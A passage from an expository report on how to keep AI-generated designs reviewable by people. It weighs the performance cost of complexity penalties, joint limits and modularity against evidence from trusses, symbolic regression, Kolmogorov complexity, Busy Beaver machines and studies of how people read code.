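Tan's framework has the most explicit rules for failure. Engineers divide a project into units of work and state in advance how they will check each one. If the evidence for an AI-made design is insufficient, they reject the design, fall back on an established method or refer it to an authorized person. Tan tried the framework on the analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that defined the part's shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same with a finer simulation grid. Under the rules, the analysis therefore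 did not pass, and the question was referred to an engineer. Tan's framework does not require anyone to understand how a design works, so engineers could use it with or without a restriction on the generator.

### What the restrictions cost

Segerie and Gédéon's prototype was a program that recognized one category of flower in photographs. It used separate tiny neural networks for petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, then combined their results. The program was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary neural network of about 1,000 parameters scored 92%, so the modular version made three times as many errors. But the researchers could see which part had failed on a given image, and they could swap in a different petal detector without noticeably hurting performance. They had to sort the image segments by hand because AI models did it too unreliably.

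This is one early experiment, and the penalty could be smaller with better coding models or larger on harder tasks. Segerie and Gédéon say the crux is whether general, human-like abilities require large, densely connected networks. They note that the chess program Stockfish gained more than 700 rating points without deep learning while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But chess has exact rules, and it is much harder to write down what makes something look like a flower. One reader of the proposal wanted to see the method reproduce a small language model, which would be a better test.

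Restricting how a generator finds its designs can also reduce performance. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coding model wrote readable rules for making predictions. When the researchers forbade it to run or write standard learning algorithms, its average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The model had to write readable rules in both cases, so the increase came from restricting the search. The experiment also shows that a reviewer can't tell from a readable design how the generator arrived at it.

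A restriction may also save reviewing time. Lee and colleagues use a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft software developers, who spent 44% of their time on tasks such as coding, testing and reviewing code. If AI made all of these tasks ten times faster, the developers' overall work would be only about 1.66 times as fast (1/(0.56 + 0.44/10)). If code review, which took 5% of their time, stayed as slow as before, that figure would fall to about 1.54. Lee and colleagues expect a broadly similar shift in chip design, so a company might accept a slightly worse chip if its engineers could review it much faster.

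Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is more optimistic and describes effective human oversight of design as a source of value. He argues, but does not measure, that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can keep the final choice without giving up much quality. Göpfert and colleagues' case is also theoretical. In their table of which measures reduce which risks, they list explainable design as reducing errors and manipulation, but not deliberate misuse. They caution that the table rests on their own judgement and call for empirical research.

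### Standards and law

Neither Tan nor Göpfert and colleagues identify a binding rule that AI-made designs must be understandable. Göpfert and colleagues write that product-safety law requires companies to analyse risks and keep unsafe products off the market, but does not define good practice during design. Tan's review covers guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, all of which deal with AI applications and the organizations that manage them. A joint European and American aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft and covers the development of machine-learning components.

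*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems. This requirement applies to the AI system rather than to the designs it produces. An opaque generator can propose a simple truss, and engineers may be unable to follow a circuit produced by a search program they fully understand. Companies can also aim for existing certification, as *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) proposes, with human engineers accountable for the final approval.

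## Complexity penalties: how they work and what they cost

Several of these proposals favour simple designs, but none specifies how much performance a simpler design is worth. A complexity penalty sets an explicit price. Each design x has a score f(x) and a complexity C(x), such as its number of parts, joints or symbols. The generator looks for the design that maximizes

f(x) − λC(x).

λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted from a design's score for each unit of complexity. Suppose the city scores its footbridge on kilograms of steel saved, counts joints as complexity and sets λ at 50. An extra joint is worth including only if it saves more than 50 kg of steel. The generator ignores complexity if λ is zero and returns the simplest bridge that meets the specification if λ is very large.

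Repeating the search with different values of λ produces a series of designs. Each has the best score available at its level of complexity, because the search would otherwise have chosen a higher-scoring design with the same C. Plotting score against complexity for these designs gives a trade-off curve, which shows the city how much performance it would lose with each simplification.

The alternative is to set a hard limit and maximize f(x) among designs with C(x) of at most k. For example, the city might allow at most eight joints. It then knows in advance how complex the bridge can be, but not how much extra steel the limit will require. In both cases C is only a proxy, because a design with few parts may still be hard to understand.

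### Trusses and Parkes's joint lengths

Trusses, which are frames of straight bars, are a good test because engineers can calculate the least material that can carry a given load. A program covers the available space with a grid of possible joints and draws a possible bar between every pair. It then chooses each bar's cross-section so that the forces balance at every joint, no bar is overstressed and the total volume is as small as possible. Unneeded bars get a cross-section of zero. The equations are linear, so a computer can quickly find the best truss for that grid. However, the result often has too many bars to build.

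In 1975 E. W. Parkes suggested adding a notional length s to every bar to represent the material in its connections. If bar i has length lᵢ and cross-section aᵢ, the program minimizes

Σ(lᵢ + s)aᵢ = Σlᵢaᵢ + sΣaᵢ.

The first term on the right is the real volume. The second is a complexity penalty, where s corresponds to λ and the summed cross-sections correspond to C. The program adds the penalty because it is minimizing.

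Suppose layout A has a volume of 100 and summed cross-sections of 60, while layout B has a volume of 104 and summed cross-sections of 40. Their counted volumes are 100 + 60s and 104 + 40s, so B has the lower counted volume when s exceeds 0.2. The city would then get layout B, which would use 4% more material than layout A would.

Parkes's method takes almost no extra computing time because the equations stay linear. However, Fairclough and Gilbert (2020), in *Layout optimization of simplified trusses using mixed integer linear programming*, point out that it penalizes short bars rather than the number of bars, so how well it works depends on the problem. With s at 0.2, a bar of length 1 is treated as 20% longer, and a bar of length 10 as only 2% longer. Ten thin bars incur the same total penalty as one bar of the same length with ten times the cross-section of each.

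*Rationalization of trusses generated via layout optimization* (He and Gilbert, 2015) compared Parkes's method with a second way of simplifying a truss. The second method starts from the grid solution, uses a program to move the joints to better positions and merges joints that come close together. One test was a cantilever, a truss that projects from its supports to carry a load. Its theoretical minimum volume is 4.3217, in units that depend on the load, the size and the strength of the material. The grid solution had a volume of 4.3541. Parkes's method gave a simpler truss with a volume of 4.3863, an increase of 0.7%. Moving the joints instead reduced the volume to 4.3318 and cut the number of bars, apparently from 163 to 64.

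Moving the joints could improve both because the original program could put joints only at grid points. The unrestricted search had fallen short of the best design, wasting more material than simplifying adds. When He and Gilbert merged fewer joints, they got a truss with 199 bars and a volume of 4.3283. The 64-bar truss had about a third as many bars but used 0.08% more material.

Parkes's method did much worse when the cantilever also had to carry its own weight. It added 6.3% to the volume, whereas moving the joints reduced the volume by 3.6% and left a simpler layout. But the joint-moving program can settle on a truss that no small movement of the joints would improve, even when a better truss exists.

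### Limiting the number of joints

Fairclough and Gilbert tested a hard limit on the number of joints. They gave each possible joint a variable that is 1 if the truss uses it and 0 if not, and required the sum to stay within the limit. They also had to stop bars from crossing, because a builder would have to treat each crossing as another joint. Their grid had 99 points, which allowed 4,851 possible bars and about 2.8 million crossing pairs. The program added a rule against a crossing pair only when a candidate truss contained that pair. With limits of 3 to 11 joints, it never added more than 17 of these rules.

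The results for a cantilever were as follows, after a final adjustment of the joint positions:

| Joints allowed | Material above the theoretical minimum | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.9% | 10 s |
| 4 | 16.8% | 16 s |
| 5 | 10.5% | 74 s |
| 6 | 4.3% | 72 s |
| 7 | 3.9% | 117 s |
| 8 | 2.9% | 257 s |
| 9 | 2.8% | 291 s |
| 11 | 1.6% | 133 s |
| No limit (20 used) | 0.8% | 4 s |

Reducing the number of joints from 20 to 8 takes about 2% more material, while reducing it from 6 to 3 takes about 26% more. These increases depend mainly on the loads and the geometry, so an AI generator designing the same cantilever could not avoid them. The computing times are specific to this program and are a poor guide to how long an AI generator would take.

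The table also shows how a penalty can miss a good design. Suppose each joint adds a fixed penalty, expressed as a percentage of the minimum volume. The seven-joint truss uses 0.4 points less material than the six-joint truss, so it scores better only if the penalty per joint is below 0.4%. It uses 1.0 point more than the eight-joint truss, so it scores better than that design only if the penalty is above 1.0%. No penalty meets both conditions, so the seven-joint truss is never selected, although it is the best available to a city that can accept at most seven joints. The five-joint truss is selected only if the penalty is between 6.24% and 6.25%.

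Where the trade-off curve has a dent, varying the penalty weights can never reach the designs inside it, whereas varying a hard limit can reach any design on the curve (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*). However, a hard limit may be so tight that no design meets it. De Weer and colleagues studied trade-offs such as volume against stiffness and found that the curves were made up of pieces from different families of designs, which can leave dents and gaps. Someone who traces such a curve with a penalty alone may wrongly conclude that no designs exist between the ones they find.

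A limit on joints can also make a design less conventional. Fairclough and Gilbert tested a symmetrical span with two loads that act at different times. With limits of six and eight joints, the best trusses were lopsided. When the researchers required symmetry, which engineers usually prefer, the program returned the same designs as it had for limits of five and seven joints.

Engineers can also set a limit on lost performance and look for the simplest design within it. In the talk *Layout optimization of simplified trusses* (2020), Fairclough and Gilbert described a program that minimizes the number of bars without raising the volume by more than a chosen amount, such as 1%, 2% or 5%. It takes about half a second, but doesn't guarantee the simplest result. *TopoCtrl* (2026) describes a way to edit a finished structure towards a chosen number of bars per joint, which is awkward to control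 in conventional structural optimization.

### Parsimony pressure in evolved programs

Genetic programming evolves computer programs or formulas in a way similar to how Thompson evolved circuits. The programs tend to keep growing after their scores have stopped improving, which specialists call bloat. A common remedy is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a constant times the program's size from its score. The bloat continues if the constant is too small, and the search produces tiny, useless programs if it is too large. A fixed size limit avoids the need to choose a constant, but the population may fill with programs just under the limit.

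Parsimony pressure can improve real performance even though it lowers the score on the test data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) explains that allowing larger programs adds more candidates, which raises the risk of choosing one that fits the data by chance. Submitting designs repeatedly to a fallible reviewer carries the same risk, since a bad one is likely to pass eventually.

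A language model can improve a program without bloating it. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a program that controlled a simulated machine. Increasing the number of calls to the model from 45 to 200 raised the average reward from 66.6 to 143.6 and shortened the code from 80 lines to 59.

### Accuracy and complexity in fitted formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Programs usually measure a formula's complexity by counting its nodes, which are its operations, variables and constants. The straight line ax + b has five: a, x, b, the multiplication and the addition. *DeepPySR* (2026) describes a typical method, which minimizes the prediction error plus a constant times the number of nodes. The method then returns the most accurate formula found at each size.

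*Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, a 2026 paper, reports how accuracy changes with formula size for the Rydberg formula, which predicts the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The paper measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula explains. A constant, which has one node, explains essentially none of it. A three-node formula from one version of the system reached an R² of 0.97, and a 35-node formula from another version reached 0.9999. Two extra nodes therefore added nearly all the accuracy, and the next 32 added about 3 percentage points. The accepted law has 15 nodes. The three-node formula is not that law, and a physicist who wanted to know why hydrogen emits those wavelengths would learn little from it.

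Someone still has to decide where on the curve to stop. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) uses a popular program that scores each formula by how much it reduces the error for each unit of complexity it adds. If the program measures the error on a logarithmic scale, the score is

(ln old error − ln new error) / added complexity.

In *PRISM-UDE* (2026), which fits formulas to the behaviour of a transistor, raising the complexity from 1 to 3 cut the error from 1.607 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.808 × 10⁻⁶, for a score of about 1.1. The researchers nevertheless chose a formula of complexity 15. Another approach is to stop when a formula is good enough. *Symbolic Extraction of Non-Perturbative Transverse-Momentum-Dependent Distributions from Drell-Yan Data* (2026) uses a formula of complexity 31 because it fits about as well as the measurement errors allow, and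 more complex formulas brought only marginal gains.

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, objects that such rules have no rigorous justification and can radically change which formula is selected. The definition of complexity is also largely arbitrary. For example, tan(x) has two nodes if the program's vocabulary includes the tangent, but five if the program must write it as sin(x)/cos(x). Desmond instead measures accuracy and complexity in the same unit, information. The best formula gives the shortest message containing both the formula and the corrections needed to recover the data. Writing down k nodes drawn from n different symbols takes k log n units, plus the information needed for any fitted numbers. With four symbols, an extra node is therefore worth adding only if it makes the data at least four times as probable.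 In bridge design, steel and ease of review have no natural common unit, so someone has to choose λ.

Even a well-founded complexity penalty can reject the right answer. Desmond tried every formula up to a certain size on measurements of exploding stars, and 36 of them ranked above the standard equation for the expansion of the universe. Desmond does not conclude that the equation is wrong. When data are limited, complexity affects the ranking more than accuracy does, so simpler formulas rank higher.

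A penalty can also be based on unfamiliarity instead of size. In a search for a formula describing the universe's earliest expansion, Desmond's method first produced exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is short but unlikely to follow from a sensible physical theory. After Desmond penalized combinations of symbols that are rare in published theories, the search returned θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²), where θ₀ and θ₁ are fitted numbers. A design generator could use the same idea to favour conventional designs over merely small ones.

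### When the first simplifications are cheap

The first simplifications tend to sacrifice little efficiency when most of the parts only refine a design that already works. Optimized trusses, for example, often contain fans of many thin bars spreading from one joint. In *Rationalization of layout optimization result by updating discretization of the design domain*, Li, Shepherd and colleagues (2019) thinned out these fans in three trusses and optimized each one again. The volume of material rose by 1.57%, 1.57% and 0.38%.

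Simplifying an optimized design may add far less material than insisting on a conventional one. In a three-dimensional example from Fairclough and Gilbert's talk, a conventional frame of three cubic cells needed 32% more material than the benchmark, while a simplified version of the optimized frame needed only 0.2% more. For a 50-metre span, the optimized design used 56% less material than a basic one, and the simplified version used 51% less. The simplified version therefore used about 11% more material than the optimized design. Whether that counts as a large penalty depends on whether the city would otherwise have built the optimized design or the basic one.

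A complex design can be simplified without losing performance if it was never the best of its size. In *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to design rules for restocking a warehouse. The usual rule is to order enough to bring the total of stock on hand and stock already on order up to a target. The models proposed changes to such formulas, and a separate program fitted the numbers and calculated the costs. The system kept every rule for which no other rule was both simpler and cheaper to operate. In tests on goods that don't expire and take 2 to 15 periods to arrive, it found rules that were simpler and performed better than three rules produced by earlier language-model systems. It found nothing better of the same size than three older rules devised by people. For one setting, Chen and colleagues also proved that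 a version of one new rule outperforms every rule in a standard class, which would be much harder to prove for an opaque design.

Limiting complexity worsens results much more when one part has to do several jobs. In Fairclough and Gilbert's span with two separate loads, the truss used 1.2% more material than the theoretical minimum with 45 joints, 8.4% more with 7 and 58.1% more with 5. Intermediate limits also took much longer to compute, with the 31-joint truss taking 38 hours, compared with 6 seconds for the one with no limit. *Mechanism-Separated Closed-Form Transition Modeling via Field Inversion and Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports a similar problem with formulas for how smooth airflow becomes turbulent, which can happen in several ways. The error of a single formula covering all of them never fell below about 0.025, even with 185 nodes. Separate formulas with 43, 49 and 87 nodes,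 about the same total, had errors between 0.00004 and 0.0016, each measured on its own type of airflow. Dividing up the task therefore reduced error far more than adding complexity did.

A curve that levels off may also reflect a poor search. Desmond gave six programs data from a bell curve, whose formula has seven nodes in its simplest form. The exhaustive search found that form, and its error dropped almost to zero at seven nodes. Another program found a needlessly complicated version with 11 nodes. The other four improved only slightly beyond five nodes, so anyone relying on them would have thought a five-node formula was about as good as a short formula could be.

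The shape of the curve also changes from one problem to the next, as *EvoMO-SR* (2026) found for formulas evolved with a language model. A city that set λ or a joint limit from experience with another bridge could therefore rule out a slightly more complex design that needs much less material. In the two-load example, a city that insisted on five joints would miss a seven-joint truss that needs 31% less material. The city would avoid this mistake if the generator returned designs of several sizes, as Chen and colleagues' system does.

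## Whether simpler designs are easier for people to understand

A complexity penalty helps a reviewer only if people can follow the designs it favours. The most general measure of complexity is description length, the number of symbols needed to write a design in a fixed language. It applies equally to bridges, circuits and programs, so it is a natural choice for a generator that designs many kinds of thing. But a short description can be very hard to understand, and experiments with human readers only partly support description length as a measure of how easy a design is to follow.

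### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. For a programming language U,

K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x},

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them.

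The choice of language affects the result, but only up to a point. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved that for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains that the constant is in effect the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. Kolmogorov thought a text as long as *War and Peace* would have practically the same complexity in any reasonable language.

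Many designs have descriptions much shorter than a novel. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large, which matters a great deal for short descriptions. Suppose a bridge generator has built a private library of 1,024 components, so 10 bits can identify any one of them. A bridge made from 20 different components then takes 200 bits to describe. A reviewer who has never seen these components also needs their definitions. At 500 bits each, the definitions add 10,000 bits, making the reviewer's description 51 times as long as the generator's. This is consistent with the theorem, because defining the whole library takes 512,000 bits and c can be at least that large. A generator that minimizes length in its own vocabulary may therefore produce designs that a reviewer finds very complicated.

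### Tiny programs that are hard to predict

Even a reader who knows the language perfectly can find a short description hard to understand. Clear examples are Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. The table below completely defines a Turing machine with five states, A to E. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

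| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, right, B | 1, left, C |
| B | 1, right, C | 1, right, B |
| C | 1, right, D | 0, left, E |
| D | 1, left, A | 1, left, D |
| E | stop | 0, left, A |

Anyone can follow these rules with a pencil. Started in state A on a tape of zeros, the machine stops after 47,176,870 steps, and nothing in the table indicates that number. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989 while working on the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the machine with a given number of states that runs longest before stopping. There are 21¹⁰ possible five-state tables, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. A four-state table takes 33 bits, and the 11 extra bits raise the longest run from 107 steps to 47 million.

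The proof that no five-state machine beats this one came only in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration sorted 181,385,789 machines into those that stop and those that run forever. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, which is far more steps than anyone could test.

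Even experts may not be able to tell whether a machine with six states stops. One such machine, Antihydra, generates a sequence that starts at 8. If a number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. The machine stops only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it never happens. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists the six-state problem as unsolved. Blanchard and colleagues caution that similar estimates have been wrong about other machines.

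Most short programs are much easier to analyse than these extreme cases, but the machines show that limiting length does not guarantee predictability. A generator under a length penalty may also be more likely than chance to produce hard cases, because the penalty rewards getting the most performance from each symbol. Thompson's tone circuit used only 32 cells, and its timing mechanism is still unexplained.

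### Logical depth

Description length can also make a design look harder to understand than it is. If the city's footbridge rested on a bank of loose rubble, a full description would have to list every stone, but an engineer would need only a few average properties of the bank. The physicist Charles Bennett makes this objection to Kolmogorov complexity in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), because the measure is highest for random strings, which have no organization to understand.

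Bennett's alternative, logical depth, measures running time. Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that the definition doesn't rely on the shortest program's running time alone because another program may be only a few bits longer and run much faster. A random string is shallow because a program can simply print it.

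A reviewer cares about the work needed to predict what a design will do, but depth measures the work needed to produce an object. Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation. The five-state table is ambitious, although it may be shallow. Bennett's depth also has a relative form, in which y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program for computing y from x is slow. If x is a design and y is a record of its behaviour, relative depth roughly measures the work needed to get from the design to the record.

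Even this is only a proxy for understanding. A computer can run all 47 million steps quickly, so a reviewer can find out when the machine stops without learning why.

### What the shortest description leaves out

Bennett notes that a shortest program is incompressible, since any pattern in it would allow a shorter program. It therefore leaves out labels, repetition and worked steps that do not affect the output, even if people rely on them.

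The program for the area of a circle, discussed earlier, shows the effect. It first finds the height of the centre, Y = (c² + ab)/(2c), and then computes π[Y² + (a − b)²/4]. Substituting the first formula into the second and simplifying gives

π(a² + c²)(b² + c²)/(4c²).

This version has 18 nodes instead of 21, counting squaring as one operation, and gives the same area. But the centre no longer appears in it, so a reader can't check the geometry one step at a time.

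Naming an intermediate step can shorten or lengthen a design, depending on how often the design uses it. Suppose a calculation takes 100 symbols and a reference to it takes 5. Naming the calculation and using it three times takes 115 symbols, while writing it out each time takes 300. If the design uses the calculation only once, naming it increases the length from 100 symbols to 105. A length penalty encourages reuse, but it also removes any named step used only once, however much that step helps the reader.

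Short names can also make code harder to understand. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which people took longer to understand code when its variables and functions had shorter names.

### Experiments with people reading code

Most of the evidence about human readers comes from software, where researchers can give many people the same piece of code and test them on it. Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 professional developers and students read short pieces of Java, say whether they understood them and answer questions that tested their understanding. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) counts 444 such evaluations. Scalabrino's team compared the results with 121 metrics, including the number of lines, the readability of comments and the reader's experience.

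*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reports that none of the metrics tracked understanding, and only one correlated even weakly (0.11) with the time people took. When Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data using combinations of metrics, they found a small but statistically significant relationship with understanding.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues then tested "cognitive complexity", which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017 specifically to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow of a program, such as a loop or a condition, and more points when one is nested inside another. Three loops in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but three loops inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, even if the two programs are equally long. The researchers pooled about 24,000 judgements of 427 pieces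 of code from ten earlier studies:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the metric accounts for about 29% of the variation in reading time. This is far more than earlier metrics did, because it measures structure rather than length. The metric correlates only weakly with correct answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for harder code by spending longer on it, which a design reviewer with a deadline might not be able to do. The code in these studies was also short and mostly simple, and six of the ten studies tested only students, so the results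 may not apply to large designs.

Readers' ratings are the least trustworthy of these measures. Wyrich and colleagues showed two groups of students the same three Java methods, each beside an invented score for how hard it was to understand. The scores marked the code as easy for one group and hard for the other. They strongly influenced the students' own ratings but had no apparent effect on how quickly or correctly the students answered questions. A generator that displayed a low complexity score beside each design could likewise make reviewers more confident without improving their understanding.

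### AI-written code

A recent experiment gives some evidence that shorter code is easier to understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Of these, 27 used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they wrote most of the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, those whose main program had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better.

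Balepur and colleagues describe this last result as exploratory. They did not assign students to long or short programs, so students who were already confused may have ended up with longer ones. In at least one case the agent added features that the task did not require, which would make a program both longer and harder to follow. Some students who found their code easy to extend credited its comments, separate modules and well-chosen names. One said the comments showed where to add features, but that it was still hard to understand everything without reviewing all the code.

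Understanding also depends on what readers already know. In the same experiment, students who did better on a preliminary quiz about web programming understood their code better, whichever tool they used. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, a 2026 experiment, compared developers' understanding of generated code with their understanding of code they had written themselves. The developers rated their understanding of the generated code slightly lower, and about half reported no difference. In interviews, however, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Program length cannot measure this difference, because a program's length is the same whoever wrote it. The difference is relevant to reviewers, who normally have to read designs that someone or something else produced.

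### FunSearch and shorter proofs

In the best-known case of short descriptions helping people, programs generated by FunSearch led researchers to a hidden symmetry in the cap set problem. When a set of points has a regular structure, a program that describes it can be much shorter than the full list, and can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the list. But this example compares a program with a list, so it is weak evidence that shorter programs are clearer than longer ones.

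Formal proofs allow a more direct comparison, because software can confirm that a shorter version still proves the same theorem. AI systems trained only to produce correct proofs often write very long ones. One proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, was 4,357 lines long and 16 times as long as the ordinary written proof.

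In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten such proofs. A simple program first deletes steps that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process repeats from the shortest valid one. This cut the average length by 87% on one set of problems and 57% on a harder set. The length measure ignores comments and does not penalize long names, so the model is not rewarded for removing them.

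Gu and colleagues want proofs that people can understand, but their experiments measured the proofs' length, running time and usefulness for training other models, not how well people understood them. Some of the shortened proofs ran much more slowly, usually because a brute-force check of every case had replaced a longer but more efficient argument. Such a proof is easy to read, but the reader may learn little from it about why the theorem is true. When the researchers minimized computing effort instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared, and the new proofs were only slightly longer.

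A proof can also become shorter by relying on results proved elsewhere, which helps only readers who know those results. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports larger reductions in length than ProofOptimizer, and its shortened proofs relied on fewer outside results in 42% to 67% of cases. The paper takes this as evidence of real simplification and better readability. In the remaining cases, readers have less text but at least as many outside results to look up.

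Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's AI-written projects with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. A proof can be made smaller by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, compared with 73% in mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs larger, compared with 13% in mathlib. Aryal concludes that many of these claims serve no purpose. Some may still guide a reader, since a step used only once always adds length. But mathlib is also written for readers and has far fewer such proofs, so removing many of the AI's extra claims would probably do no harm.

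Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can often ignore the length of its proof. The Busy Beaver proof has 27,274 lines, but Blanchard and colleagues explain that a reader who trusts the checking software needs to read only the 121-line file that states the result and defines its terms. Proof length matters more to a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true.

### What a better penalty would measure

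A better penalty would measure how much a design adds to what the reviewer already knows. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, here the design, when given y, here the reviewer's knowledge. *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that extra information can never lengthen this program by more than a constant.

The bridge with 20 private components took 200 bits in the generator's vocabulary and 10,200 bits for the reviewer. Suppose another bridge uses 60 standard components that the reviewer knows and can identify with 10 bits each, or 600 bits in total. An ordinary length penalty favours the first bridge, while a penalty based on the reviewer's knowledge strongly favours the second. The penalty on a new component would fall once reviewers had learned it, so a useful invention would not stay at a disadvantage.

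The main difficulty is that nobody can write down everything a reviewer knows, and reviewers differ. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly either, although compressing a file gives an upper limit. Practical measures therefore need a substitute for the reviewer's knowledge. Desmond's penalty on combinations of symbols that are rare in published theories uses the literature. The test in which an AI system rebuilds a neural network from a 200-word description uses the AI system's own knowledge, so it will underestimate how hard the network is for the reviewer to understand if the system knows more than the reviewer does.

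Conditional length would still give a low penalty to the five-state Turing machine, because every instruction in its table is familiar. The penalty therefore also needs a term for how hard it is to predict what a design does. Computing effort could serve as that term, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that adding it need not make designs much longer. Developers could set the weights of the two terms by measuring how long reviewers take to answer questions about sample designs correctly, rather than by asking reviewers to rate their own understanding.

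## Modular designs and their performance cost

The penalties described so far apply to a whole design. A restriction can instead limit how the parts affect each other, so that a reviewer can check a few at a time. Engineers do this by building from modules, each of which has its own function and connects to the rest of the design only through a defined interface, as a light bulb connects to a lamp through its socket. Modularity can make a design much easier to check, but often makes it heavier or larger.

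### Two ways to build a trailer

*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) calls a product modular if each function belongs to one component and the interfaces between components are decoupled. Two components are coupled if a useful change to one forces a change to the other. In an integral product, components share functions, have coupled interfaces, or both.

Ulrich illustrates the difference with two cargo trailers. Each has to connect to a vehicle, protect the cargo from the weather, reduce air drag, carry the load, cushion it and transfer its weight to the road. The modular trailer has a separate component for each job, including a box, a hitch, a bed, springs and wheels. The integral trailer has a slotted upper shell and a slotted lower shell, and the strip of shell between two slots acts as a spring. Straps hang the cargo from the springs in the upper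 shell, and the axle attaches to the spring in the lower one. The shells therefore keep out the rain, carry the load and provide the suspension.

An engineer who wants a softer ride can change only the springs on the modular trailer, but on the integral trailer has to recut the shell and then check that it can still carry the load.

Giving each component one function is not enough to make a design modular. If the trailer's box has a slot that fits around the edge of the bed, a thicker bed requires a new box. A different joint between the box and the bed removes this dependency.

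Most real products are partly modular. A tyre is highly integral inside, for example, but a trailer maker can treat it as a module.

### How modules shorten a review

A design with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so a design with 20 parts has 190 pairs. A reviewer who knows nothing about the design's structure has to consider whether the parts in each pair could interfere with each other.

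Now suppose the 20 parts form four modules of five. Each module contains 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs, so the four contain 40. The modules themselves form another 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs, each of which the reviewer can check at the interface. The total is 46, about a quarter of the 190 pairs in the unstructured design. The saving is larger for hazards that arise only when three parts combine. The unstructured design has 1,140 groups of three parts, while the modular design has 40 within its modules, plus 4 groups of three modules.

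Dividing a design into ever smaller modules eventually makes the review longer again. A reviewer of a 20-part design has 91 pairs to check with two equal modules, 46 with four, 40 with five and 55 with ten. With 20 modules of one part each, the number returns to 190. The count also treats each interface as a single check, however much passes through it. *Correlating Integrative Complexity With System Modularity* (Sinha, Suh and de Weck, 2018) notes that dividing a system into modules redistributes its complexity and doesn't necessarily reduce it.

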